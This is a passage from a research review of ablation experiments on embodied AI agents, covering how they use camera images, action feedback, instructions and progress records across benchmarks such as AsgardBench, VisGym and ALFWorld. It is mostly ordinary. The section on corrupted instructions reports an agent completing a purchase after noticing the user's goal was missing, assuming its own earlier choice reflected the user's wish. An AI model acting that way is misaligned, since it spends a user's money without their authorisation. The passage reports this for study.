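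GPT-4o did slightly better without images on tasks that identify an object by its colour or shape. It scored 52% without images and 46% with them in EB-ALFRED, and 74% and 68% in EB-Habitat. Each gain is only three tasks, but the result suggests that an agent doesn't necessarily need its camera to follow an instruction that describes an object's appearance.

The results were different for tasks that require small movements. Without images, GPT-4o lost 40 points in EB-Navigation, and its score on the long tasks there fell from 55% to zero. It kept more than half of its score in EB-Manipulation, perhaps because the agent's input for those tasks includes estimated object positions as numbers. This pattern fits an error analysis by Yang and colleagues, who examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures and attributed 33% of those in EB-Manipulation to perception, compared with 4% in EB-ALFRED.

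EmbodiedBench removed the feedback only on the 50 basic tasks in EB-ALFRED. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 points and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's by 8. Removing the image on the same tasks lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 2 points, from 64% to 62%. Feedback seems to have mattered more than the image for GPT-4o, although 10 points is only five tasks. Worked examples in the prompt mattered more than either. The agents normally received ten, and success dropped to around 40% with none.

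These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. A model with better vision might gain more from the same images, while one that plans better might need them less.

### AsgardBench's three grades of feedback

Tupini and colleagues designed AsgardBench partly because of results like these, so its standard feedback reports only success or failure. Its 108 tasks fall into 12 types, such as frying a potato slice or cleaning a mirror, and most types vary in the same way as the coffee task. A "find" action brings any named object into view, so the agent never has to search.

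They ran nine models with and without images, and six of those models with all three grades of feedback. Each cell below gives the success rate with images, then the rate with text only.

| Model | No feedback | Success or failure | Reason for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 / 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 / 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 / 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 / 14.2 | 68.8 / 21.9 | 66.4 / 41.4 |
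| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 / 8.3 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 35.2 / 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 / 2.8 | 30.6 / 8.3 | 36.1 / 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 / 0.0 | 23.4 / 4.2 | 41.2 / 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 / 3.0 | 7.4 / 7.9 | 11.8 / 16.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 / 4.6 | 5.8 / 6.7 | 11.1 / 9.5 |

With the standard feedback, images more than doubled the success of the seven best models but did not help the two weakest.

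Detailed feedback could replace the image for some models. When given the reason for each failure but no images, Qwen3-VL, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4 Maverick matched or beat their scores from the standard setup with images. Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.6V and GPT-4o scored far below their standard results.

That comparison changes both the image and the feedback. Comparing the two numbers within the last column is fairer, because both versions read the same messages. Images added 18.5 points to Qwen3-VL's score with the standard feedback, but none once the messages gave reasons. Kimi-K2.5's gain from images fell from 46.9 points to 25.0, while GPT-4o's grew from 19.2 to 32.6. GPT-4o's gain may have grown because a message that a mug must be in the sink is more useful to an agent that can also see where the mug is. Or the messages may have corrected some of GPT-4o's many visual mistakes.

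A text-only agent can succeed in AsgardBench partly because even the bare feedback can reveal what the image shows. Under the rules in the prompt, nothing can go into a dirty bowl or onto a dirty plate, so if the agent fails to put food on a plate, it can suspect that the plate is dirty and wash it. But the limits on each episode restrict trial and error. An episode normally ends after 1.5 times the number of steps in a known solution (with a minimum of 15 steps), or after twice that solution's number of steps (with a minimum of 20) if the agent is still trying new things. It also ends after ten failed actions in a row.

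### Removing the image, the feedback and the notes from one agent

Tupini and colleagues also removed several smaller aids one at a time, including the "Things to Remember" notes, which serve as a progress indicator that the agent writes. Their experiments therefore come close to testing the image, action feedback and progress indicator separately in the same agent. The table gives the change in success from the standard setup, in percentage points.

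| Model | No images | No feedback | No notes | No previous image | No hand overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | −46.9 | −13.6 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −18.5 | −5.5 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −8.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | −22.3 | −7.5 | −2.8 | −7.5 | −14.9 |
| GPT-4o | −19.2 | −2.1 | +6.5 | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +5.1 | +0.9 | −4.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | +0.9 | +1.4 | +3.2 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

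In the top four rows, removing the images hurt performance far more than removing the feedback. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on EB-ALFRED's basic tasks. Both experiments include GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the tasks and the setup. Unlike AsgardBench's standard feedback, EB-ALFRED's feedback includes possible reasons for failure. AsgardBench's tasks also depend on details the agent usually has to see, such as dirt.

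The notes helped the three strongest models in the table and seem to have hurt the other three. A weaker model may write down something false and then rely on it. The changes are small, and chance could explain some of them. The test also understates how much the agents depend on progress information, because without the notes they still had the numbered history and their previous plan, which both show how far along the task is.

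Objects that an agent holds in AI2-THOR appear to float, so the researchers drew a translucent hand over them. Without this hand overlay, all six models did worse, and GLM-4.6V lost almost half of its success. Yet the action history already contained the missing fact, because an agent that has just read "PICKUP Mug Success" is holding a mug. In one episode, a model holding a mug of coffee looked for a floating object, saw none, and wrongly concluded that its hands were empty. The prompt had encouraged it to trust the image over the text by telling it to check the image for a held object and to use the feedback when the image was ambiguous.

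Tupini and colleagues conclude that seeing the previous image helps, but their results are mixed. Without it, four models did worse, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 gained one or two tasks, and the two weakest models improved slightly. They also report that detailed feedback raised performance for every model, although Kimi-K2.5 scored 2.4 points lower with it. Scores varied between runs even at the setting that should minimise randomness. The researchers reported the median of several runs for most models but ran GPT-5.2 only once.

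The best models attempted the fewest impossible actions. Weaker models often made mistakes about what they were holding, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, but strong and weak models tried to use objects outside their view at similar rates. Weaker models also tended to repeat themselves or fail many times in a row until the episode ended, while stronger ones usually ran out of steps. The weaker models therefore received, and perhaps read, failure messages without changing what they did.

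### Visual puzzles without written feedback

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 17 visual tasks, including mazes, jigsaws and the control of a simulated robot arm. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of the easier episodes and 26.0% of the harder ones. After each action, the model normally receives a new image and a short message, such as a report that a move was out of bounds.

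The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V with these messages removed from four tasks: a maze seen from above, a maze seen from inside, a sliding-block puzzle, and equations made of matchsticks. The average success of all four models fell. In principle, a model can detect a blocked move without a message by seeing that nothing moved between the images before and after it.

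Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on written feedback and respond less to visual feedback. The claim about written feedback follows from the experiment, but the claim about visual feedback is harder to establish because they didn't remove the images for comparison. The written feedback also reports badly formatted actions, which look the same as blocked moves in an image. VisGym normally includes the number of remaining steps in its feedback, so removing the feedback may have removed that count too.

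Models can benefit from feedback on average and still often ignore it. In one common failure, models kept walking into a wall after a message had reported the collision.

In another experiment, they separated poor vision from poor planning by replacing the image with a drawing of the same state made of text characters. GPT-5 did much better with the text on most of the four tasks, often succeeding three or four times as frequently. It could evidently plan well enough to solve many of these puzzles but had trouble reading them from a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. The two open-weight models did poorly in both formats, so better vision alone would probably not have helped them much.

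The matchstick equations were the exception, with all four models doing better with the picture, probably because the digits looked distorted when drawn in text characters. Converting an image to text can therefore create a new perceptual problem, and a researcher who used only this task would have concluded that the models do better with images in general.

Wang and colleagues also shortened the interaction history in four tasks. Models generally did better as the history grew from one turn to about four, then worse when they received all of it. The effect varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from long histories in the maze seen from above but did steadily worse as the history grew in the sliding-block puzzle. Each turn contains an image, an action and a message, so this experiment can't show whether old images or old text made performance worse.

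In another experiment, models received a picture of the solved puzzle at the start. This helped on most tasks, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with it on the matchstick equations and a puzzle about ordering zoomed-in pictures, where they often stopped too early. When asked whether the starting picture and the solution looked exactly the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered yes for 57% of the matchstick pairs and 80% of the zoom pairs. An agent that makes this mistake may stop because it thinks the puzzle is already solved.

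### Robot policies without the image

Robot policies that choose movements directly receive no written feedback, but they can use readings from sensors in the robot's joints and gripper. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one input at a time from a small policy on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks from the previous section, and ran 500 episodes for each of the four groups of tasks.

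| Missing input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Robot's own state | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

Without the image, success fell from 85.2% to 31.8% on the long tasks but only from 99.6% to 96.0% on the object tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that the layout in the object tasks is fixed and only the target object changes, so the robot can find its way using its joint positions and the rest of its input. The wrist camera has its own row, so the no-image condition may have left the wrist view in place, in which case the robot that scored 96.0% could still see.

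In every group, removing the robot's own state hurt performance more than removing the image. This state includes the arm's position, so, like action feedback, it gives the policy the result of its last movement.

The policy without this state also shows why an ablation needs testing on full episodes. It predicted movements in recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full policy did, which suggests that Chen and colleagues trained it without the missing input. Yet it completed only 18.2% of the object tasks. The researchers then restarted the simulation from moments shortly before its failed grasps. The full policy completed 94.4% of these episodes, so most of the situations were recoverable, but the policy without state completed only 5.6%.

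### A planner that cannot see what happened

An agent with neither an image nor feedback has only a record of the actions it attempted. Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *WorldGuide* with a system that generates instructional videos, such as cooking videos. A planner chooses a step, a video model generates a clip of it, and the planner watches the clip before choosing the next step. The system is not an embodied agent in the usual sense, because its observations are clips it generated itself, but its planner must also find out whether its last action worked.

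The researchers removed the clips from the planner's input but kept the goal and the list of actions it had requested. Task success fell from 33.33% to 14.72%. A version that chose all its steps in advance scored 11.71%, so the list of past requests added very little.

The plans themselves differed much less. A language model judged that 86.41% of the plans made without clips would reach the goal if every step worked, compared with 91.75% of the plans made with them. Deria and colleagues argue that a planner needs the clips because the video model often fails to carry out a step, and the planner can respond to a failure it can see.

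Part of the loss may have another cause. Without the clips, the score for the videos' visual appeal also fell, from 49.4 to 36.8, although the same model generated the videos. If the planner was trained with clips, the unfamiliar input may have disrupted it, as a blank image might.

### Fewer collisions with a camera

*IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the most recent models in these comparisons, including models from 2026 in its current version. The agent has to reach a given point in a simulated warehouse while forklifts and workers move around. At each step it receives a camera image, its own position, the goal's position, the distance between them and a record of its last five steps. The distance to the goal is a progress indicator, and every condition includes it.

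The researchers varied the other inputs to Gemini-3.8-Flash and also added an overhead map, which a real warehouse robot might not have. They defined the collision rate as the percentage of forward moves that fell noticeably short of the intended distance.

| Camera | Map | Last five steps | Success | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 59.4 | 4.9 |
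| No | Yes | No | 62.5 | 25.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50.0 | 6.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.3 | 4.4 |

When the agent had only a camera, removing the record of recent steps lowered success from 59.4% to 9.4%. Without the record, an agent can't tell that it has already tried to go around an obstacle on the left, and may turn back and forth in front of the obstacle. The record includes past actions, positions and observations, so it isn't clear which of these the agent needed.

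No condition removes all visual input, since the map is also an image. The closest comparison is between the two rows with a map and no record of recent steps. Adding the camera lowered success from 62.5% to 50.0%, but it cut the collision rate from 25.5% to 6.4%. Li and colleagues warn that the prompts for these two conditions differed in other ways, so the camera may not explain the whole change. Still, the map doesn't replace a view of the pallet or forklift directly ahead. The success rate can miss differences in collisions because a collision doesn't end an episode in IndustryNav, so an agent can hit several obstacles and still succeed.

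## Comparing with a script and editing one signal at a time

An ablation can miss an agent's dependence on a fact that appears in two of its inputs. If a room description and an action list both show a bowl in cabinet 4, for example, the agent can lose either one and still find the bowl.

Chen and Chen designed the LOOKOUT evaluation protocol for this problem. They compare trained agents with a script that uses very little information, edit one input at a time, and run full episodes with one or both inputs degraded. They use the text version of ALFWorld, so each observation is a few sentences about the room.

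### A script that solves ALFWorld

The script, called Patrol, starts with a record of where each kind of object tended to be in the training games. If the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol visits the places where bowls were most common, opens any that are closed, and at each stop checks only whether a bowl is there. In one game, it finds the bowl at the third cabinet, then runs a fixed sequence for that type of task (take, clean, place) and finishes in ten steps.

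Patrol never checks whether its actions worked, yet it solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. It also solves 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms. In one of its two failures, the missing ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in Patrol's search order. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert solves only 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it has access to the true state of the room. A trained agent could therefore score above 90% with little more than a good search order and the ability to recognise an object's name.

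A second version of Patrol ignores the observation and finds the bowl from the admissible-action list alone, and it also solves every unseen game. To check what it depends on, Chen and Chen gave it a decoy list that offered the target object at every stop. Its success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads the observation still solved every game.

Using a decoy list is more informative than removing the list. When Chen and Chen removed the list, none of the trained agents solved any game, partly because the list also supplies the exact wording of each action. One agent kept trying to go to "coffee table 1" when the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". The decoy list keeps the wording and spoils only the information about where the target is.

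Patrol's results show that either input is sufficient for the benchmark. They don't show how any trained agent uses them.

### Measuring the response to an edit

ALFWorld prompts usually keep the inputs separate. For example, the template in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) has one slot each for the history, the current observation and the admissible actions, so a researcher can edit one without changing the others.

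Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited each one to change the correct next action.

| Situation | Number | Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is absent and the expert moves on | 400 | Add the target | Take it |
| The target is present and the expert takes it | 247 | Remove the target | Keep searching |
| The agent's last manipulation succeeded | 381 | Replace the message with "Nothing happens" | Repeat the action |
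| The expert opens a closed receptacle | 348 | Show it as open and empty | Move on |

They made each edit in the observation alone, in the action list alone, and in both. They then measured the agent's responsiveness, which is the signed change in the probability of the action that the edit should affect:

Rₑ = σₑ [π(Aₑ | xᵉ) − π(Aₑ | x)]

Here x is the original input, xᵉ is the edited input and Aₑ is the action whose likelihood the edit should change. The sign σₑ is +1 if the edit should make that action more likely and −1 if less likely. An agent that fully follows the edit scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

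Suppose that an agent standing at a cabinet with a bowl in it takes the bowl in seven of eight sampled responses. A researcher deletes the bowl from the observation but leaves "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" in the action list, and the agent now takes the bowl in three of eight responses. The edit should make taking the bowl less likely, so

R = −1 × (3/8 − 7/8) = 0.5

If the researcher instead deletes only the list entry and the agent still tries to take the bowl in six of eight responses, R is −1 × (6/8 − 7/8) = 0.125. This agent responds more to the observation than to the list.

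The agent in this example could not have scored above 7/8, because it took the bowl only seven times out of eight to begin with. A low score can therefore mean that an agent ignored the edit or that it rarely chose the right action in the first place. Qwen2.5-1.5B without ALFWorld training solves 3.0% of unseen games and scores only 0.22 even when the edit appears in both inputs. It isn't clear which explanation applies to it.

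An agent's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so Chen and Chen also made irrelevant edits, such as adding an unrelated object or reordering the list. For their strongest agent, these edits shifted the distribution of actions by 0.21, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Sampling again from the same prompt shifted it by 0.20, so the agent seems to have reacted to the content of the relevant edits rather than to any change in the prompt.

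### Degrading two inputs at once

That agent, GiGPO-7B, is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on ALFWorld with the reinforcement learning method GiGPO. The other trained agents are smaller models that learned with GiGPO or one of two more common methods, GRPO and PPO. The table gives their success on the 134 unseen games and compares the drops in success when each input is degraded alone with the drop when both are degraded.

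| Agent | Normal | Observations emptied | Decoy list | Both | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 67.9 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 44.8 | 53.7 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 | 41.0 |

GiGPO-7B loses 17.2 points when its observations are empty and 8.2 points when the list contains decoys. It loses 67.9 points when both inputs are degraded, far more than the 25.4 expected if they contributed independently. Most of the information GiGPO-7B gets from these inputs is available from either one, so each ablation alone greatly understates how much the model depends on them.

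The gap is much smaller for the other agents. GRPO-1.5B loses more than two thirds of its success without observations, so a single ablation would have been enough to identify its main source of information. But its two separate losses add up to most of its normal score, so the joint loss could not be much larger than their sum.

For the two GiGPO agents, the edits give results similar to the script comparison. GiGPO-7B responds more to edits of the observation (0.50) than to edits of the list (0.25), while GiGPO-1.5B responds more to edits of the list (0.44) than to edits of the observation (0.24). Their success rates alone would give a developer no reason to expect this difference.

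The agent that scored 74.6% had neither action feedback nor a description of the room, so its score doesn't show how well an agent does on feedback alone. In ALFWorld, the message about the last action is part of the observation, so emptying the observation removes both. Chen and Chen also emptied the earlier observations in the agent's history, which left it with only the task, its last two actions and the action list.

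The list of available actions can replace both kinds of missing information. For instance, once the agent is holding the bowl, the list no longer includes picking it up and instead includes places to put it. To separate the effects of vision and feedback, a benchmark must be able to vary them independently, as AsgardBench does with its different levels of feedback.

### Reports of failure that change nothing

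When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful manipulation with "Nothing happens" and changed the action list to match, GiGPO-7B and PPO-1.5B barely reacted, each with a responsiveness of 0.03. GiGPO-1.5B scored 0.08. These low scores suggest that the three agents don't rely heavily on action feedback, because an agent that did should react when the feedback reports a failure. Only GRPO-1.5B reacted noticeably, at 0.30, and it isn't clear why.

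GiGPO-7B responds to the contents of the room and the list of permitted actions, but it makes almost no use of the message about its last action. This is evidence against the simple explanation that agents neglect their observations because they trust the feedback. GiGPO-7B behaves more like an agent that continues a learned sequence, as in the copying of past actions described earlier.

Chen and Chen then ran games in which actions really fail. Each manipulation that the environment accepts has a 30% chance of doing nothing. They call these failures silent, but the observation reads "Nothing happens", so an agent that reads its feedback can detect them.

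Patrol's success falls from 100% to 33.6% under these conditions. This is about the rate expected for a script that never checks whether its actions succeeded, since a task with three manipulations has a 0.7³ = 34% chance of no failures. When Patrol is given a rule to repeat any action that returns "Nothing happens", it solves every unseen game again and needs fewer than two extra steps on average.

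GiGPO-7B immediately repeats a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases (3%), yet it still solves 87.3% of the games, only 4.5 points below its normal rate. It discovers the failure later, when the next manipulation is not available. For example, if it failed to pick up the bowl, it may reach the sink and find no option to clean the bowl in the action list. The list again substitutes for the feedback. Discovering failures late adds 7.4 steps per episode, but an episode can last 50 steps and most tasks need far fewer, so the success rate hardly changes. It would probably fall further under a tighter step limit.

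The wording of the message may also matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents that use software tools and found that those trained on clean demonstrations often treated a response as confirmation even when it explicitly redirected them. Agents trained with reinforcement learning adapted better to explicit corrections, but both kinds did worse with ambiguous responses such as an empty result. "Nothing happens" is also ambiguous, so GiGPO-7B might react to a message saying that it had failed to pick up the bowl and should try again, but nobody has tested this.

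Repeating a failed action isn't always right. It works in LOOKOUT because the failures are random, but it would be useless if the agent's hand were full. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies the opposite fault in small models, which repeat a software command immediately after an error message. It notes that most agent systems keep the exact failed command in the history, followed by the error. An agent that always repeats and an agent that never repeats may both be ignoring the message, but the first would pass LOOKOUT's test. A better test would include both failures that call for a retry and failures that call for a different action.

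### False hints and unfamiliar tests

Chen and Chen also added a hint to the task, naming a place to look for the target. With a true hint, GiGPO-7B solved 99.3% of unseen games. With a false one, it solved 64.9%, a loss of 26.9 points. It went to the named place first in every unseen game.

Going to the hinted place first is reasonable, since the agent has no reason to doubt the hint. But one wrong stop should add only a few steps, so most of the loss probably comes from what the agent does after finding nothing. The smaller GiGPO agent lost 17.2 points to false hints in unseen rooms but only 2.8 in familiar ones.

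The most serious limitation of these tests is that the decoy lists and random failures never occur in the agents' training. The agents therefore had no opportunity to learn to retry after a random failure, and no reason to check a list that had always been accurate. The results describe what these agents do now, but don't establish that they couldn't use the neglected input after some practice. Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on the altered games, which would help to distinguish a lack of perception from a lack of exposure to these conditions.

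They also ran each game only once per agent, and all their agents are Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Agents trained on demonstrations, or without an action list, may use their inputs differently. Much stronger models can recover from some failures. In *LEAF* (2026), a robot agent run by Claude Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt in 57 of 102 test cases from 34 tasks. It kept its full history and succeeded in 36 of those 57 within two more attempts. Some of those retries might have worked without the history, so the count doesn't measure how much the agent used it.

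### When accurate feedback does harm

Corrupting a signal can also make an agent succeed more often. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four joints that block one another. The agent has to move one particular joint and find out by trial and error which of the others must move first. OpenAI's o1 model chose a joint, a robot arm tried to move it, and the model received a new observation. Depending on the trial, this was a colour image, an image with depth information, or an exact written description of every joint's position.

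The model solved 80% of the trials with each type of observation. It reached that rate after 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the exact descriptions, even though it misjudged the result of its actions more often with the images (about 22% of the time, compared with 5%). With only ten trials of each type, the difference in speed is weak evidence, but it led Zenkri and Brock to ask whether the mistakes were helping.

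They tested this with GPT-4o in a text-only simulation, randomly reversing some of the reported outcomes, so the model might be told that a joint had moved when it hadn't. With accurate reports, it solved 23.3% of 30 trials. Its success rate peaked at roughly 66%, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, and declined as more were reversed. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, although 40% was the best of the six noise levels they tried.

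A report that is false 40% of the time can convey at most 1 − H(0.4) = 0.03 bits about a yes-or-no outcome, where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, while an accurate report can convey a full bit. The model's improvement therefore can't be explained by it learning more about the puzzle from the reports.

Zenkri and Brock attribute the improvement to fewer repetitive loops, which they define as sequences of three or more actions that appear at least twice in a trial. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. At the 40% noise level, the figure was about a quarter lower. Conditions with fewer loops tended to have higher success (r = −0.69). When a joint doesn't move, an accurate report is identical to the previous one, so little in the model's input prompts a different choice. A false report changes that input and may break the loop.

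The link between loops and success is only a correlation, and the two experiments used different OpenAI models, both now outdated. Still, the agent seems to have been responding to the feedback, and the accurate version kept it in loops. So if success rises when an ablation makes feedback less accurate, that doesn't necessarily show that the agent wasn't using the feedback.

Records of past failures may do similar damage. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), Qwen3-8B succeeded less often in ALFWorld games where failed actions and error messages took up more of its history. Harder games also produce more errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the records lowered the success rate. To test this, the researchers also inserted or deleted failure records and compared each altered episode with a matched one with an unaltered history.

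Loops have better remedies than giving the agent false information. *RLiD* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, and most of the inspected failures were loops in which the agent circled between three or four receptacles while other cabinets stayed closed. Adding a short record of visited and unvisited places raised success on unseen games from 91.8% to 97.8%. A program keeps this record, so the model no longer has to reconstruct it from its history.

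### Corrupting the instruction or the history

Researchers can edit the instruction in the same way as the feedback. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with the meaningless text "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged. They did this in 150 situations from ALFWorld, 150 from ScienceWorld (a text game about science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). The models could either act or ask the user a question.

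GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the context suggested a particular next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but only 28.9% of the time when the next step was an open choice.

Some of this behaviour is sensible. An agent that has carried a phone to a safe can guess its task from what it has already done, and opening the safe does little harm if the guess is wrong. A purchase by Qwen3.5-Plus in one WebShop episode is harder to defend. The model had already selected grey curtains when it noted that the user's goal was missing. It assumed that the user must have wanted grey because it had chosen grey itself, and bought the curtains.

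A second experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids the problem of reasonable guesses. They replaced the instruction with a complete one that made the recorded action wrong. For example, if the recorded action selected blue, the new instruction might ask for red. They measured how often a model still chose the recorded action at successive stages of fine-tuning on correct demonstrations.

In most settings, the models made this mistake more often as training progressed. Over the same period, their attention shifted from the words of the task toward the current observation. Training a model to restate the task before acting didn't solve the problem. One such model wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

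Liu and colleagues partly corrected this by adding a training penalty when the recorded response became too likely after the task was replaced with a different one. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on types of task absent from training rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The replacement tasks had to resemble the originals for the penalty to help much, as random ones gave little or no benefit.

These agents used the observation as a cue for the usual next step, without checking whether that step served the task. An agent can therefore respond strongly to an edited observation and still be following a routine, so a thorough test would also edit the instruction.

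There is less evidence about the history. Chen and Chen cite a finding from another 2026 paper, *When History Fails to Become Experience* by Liu, Wang and colleagues, that agents ignore shuffled histories. Shuffling keeps every past action and message but destroys their order. An agent that acts the same way afterwards isn't using the order, but it may still be using the history as a list of places it has searched, which may be all it needs to find a bowl. The order matters more when an agent has picked something up and put it down again, because only the later action shows whether its hand is empty.

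### From receiving an image to acting on it

Signals are easiest to edit when they are text. For robots with cameras, researchers more often have to infer which signals an agent used from a log of its behaviour, and it isn't obvious what to look for. RobotWorld, a benchmark of 84 simulated robot tasks by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), helps because its records show separately whether an agent received an image, opened one for inspection, and changed its actions afterwards.

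Robot commands in RobotWorld can return camera images automatically, and an agent can also open an image with a separate request. Over the 84 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 made 568 such requests and solved 13 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra made 56 and solved 16. Astra made no separate requests on 66 tasks, but counting requests would badly underestimate its use of vision because it also used the images that came with its feedback. In a block-stacking task, for example, it used those images to guide the gripper to the first block, and lifted the block before running any image-processing code.

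Yang and colleagues propose a stricter standard for RobotWorld, that "feedback matters when it changes execution." While inserting a charger, Astra tried to rotate its idle arm's camera to check the alignment, but the motion planner rejected the command. Astra then lowered the arm, moved it closer and repeated the rotation successfully. In a pouring task, Kimi K3 knocked over the bottle and correctly reported that its gripper had missed. It still kept trying with the same arm until step 240 of 400, and changed its approach too late to finish.

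An agent's written comment on an observation is even weaker evidence that the agent used the observation. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent looking for a statue. The agent arrives at a shelf, reads that the statue is there, writes that it has found the statue, and walks to the next shelf. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines this kind of failure in simple grid worlds by estimating an agent's beliefs separately from its choices. It concludes that agents sometimes have the information they need but make mistakes in turning it into action.

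A changed action is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the agent used the message. An agent's choices vary from one run to the next, and RobotWorld includes only one episode for each model and task, so Astra might have moved its arm even if the planner had accepted the first command. To test this, a researcher could return the simulation to that moment, change the message, and sample the agent's next command many times. If the commands differ by more than they do when the message stays the same, the agent is using the message. Running those episodes to the end would show whether using it helps.

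The same test on an image takes more care. An image edited to show a bottle upright may conflict with the previous frame, or with a gripper reading that shows contact with something lying on its side, and the agent may react to the conflict instead of the bottle. A simulator can avoid some of these conflicts by changing the object itself and re-rendering the scene, as long as the earlier images and messages also fit the new state.

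## Progress signals and knowing when a task is finished

A robot holding a radio may get the same camera image just before and just after it presses the power button, although the correct next action differs. A progress indicator can separate the two cases. It substitutes for a memory of earlier steps and helps the agent choose its next subgoal and decide when to stop. A sharper current image wouldn't supply this information, so an agent that relies on a progress indicator isn't necessarily neglecting its camera. However, it risks following a wrong indicator when the image would have shown the error.

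*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a real-robot task in which the same view appears at different stages and requires different actions. A single fine-tuned policy completed 1 of 20 trials, while a system whose planner tracked the finished stages completed 13. But the second system was also trained differently, and on a simpler task it raised the number of completed trials from 4 to 13. Tracking stages therefore probably explains only part of the improvement.

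### A record the agent writes itself

Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave a robot a progress record written in ordinary sentences. At each decision, a VLM reads the instruction ℓ, the current observation oₜ and its previous record mₜ₋₁. It then writes a new record and the next subtask sₜ:

(mₜ, sₜ) = f(oₜ, ℓ, mₜ₋₁)

A second model turns the subtask and the current observation into the next 30 low-level actions. The record keeps details such as the radio's colour and location while the robot needs them, then reduces each finished step to a short clause. The episode ends when the record indicates the task is complete.

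An error in such a record can last because each update starts from the previous one. For example, the radio might slip from the gripper when the record already states that the robot picked it up. Unless the model checks that statement against the image, it will probably keep it in the next update, treat the pickup as done, and move on to the button. The notes in AsgardBench carry the same risk.

Checking the record against new images can make it much more reliable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of making a correct record false. If the agent never corrects its record, the chance that it is false after 30 updates is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If each new image leads the agent to correct an existing error half the time, that chance settles near 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or 4%. However, the agent can't correct a false record that has already caused the episode to end.

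Xu and colleagues compared their system with π0.5, one of the robot policies from the earlier tests of neglected instructions. They measured the average share of stages each system completed.

| Task | π0.5 | With language memory |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sort four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

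In one radio episode, π0.5 picked up the radio and then selected putting it on the table as the next step, skipping the button. With the progress record, pressing the button remained the next step. A progress record should prevent this kind of error, but the averages are weaker evidence than they look. In the one-package task, the whole gain came from the first three stages, while success rates in the last three were the same for both systems. On the real robot, each stage that improved had one more success in 20 trials.

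The record didn't fully prevent skipped steps either. With language memory, the robot put the radio down in 20% of episodes but pressed the button in only 10%, so it sometimes put down a radio that was still off. Xu and colleagues attribute the failed presses mainly to imprecise movement, which a text record can't fix.

The comparison also changes more than the memory, because the new system has a separate planning model that π0.5 lacks. Isolating the memory's effect would require running the same planner with its record erased before each decision.

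### Estimating progress from video

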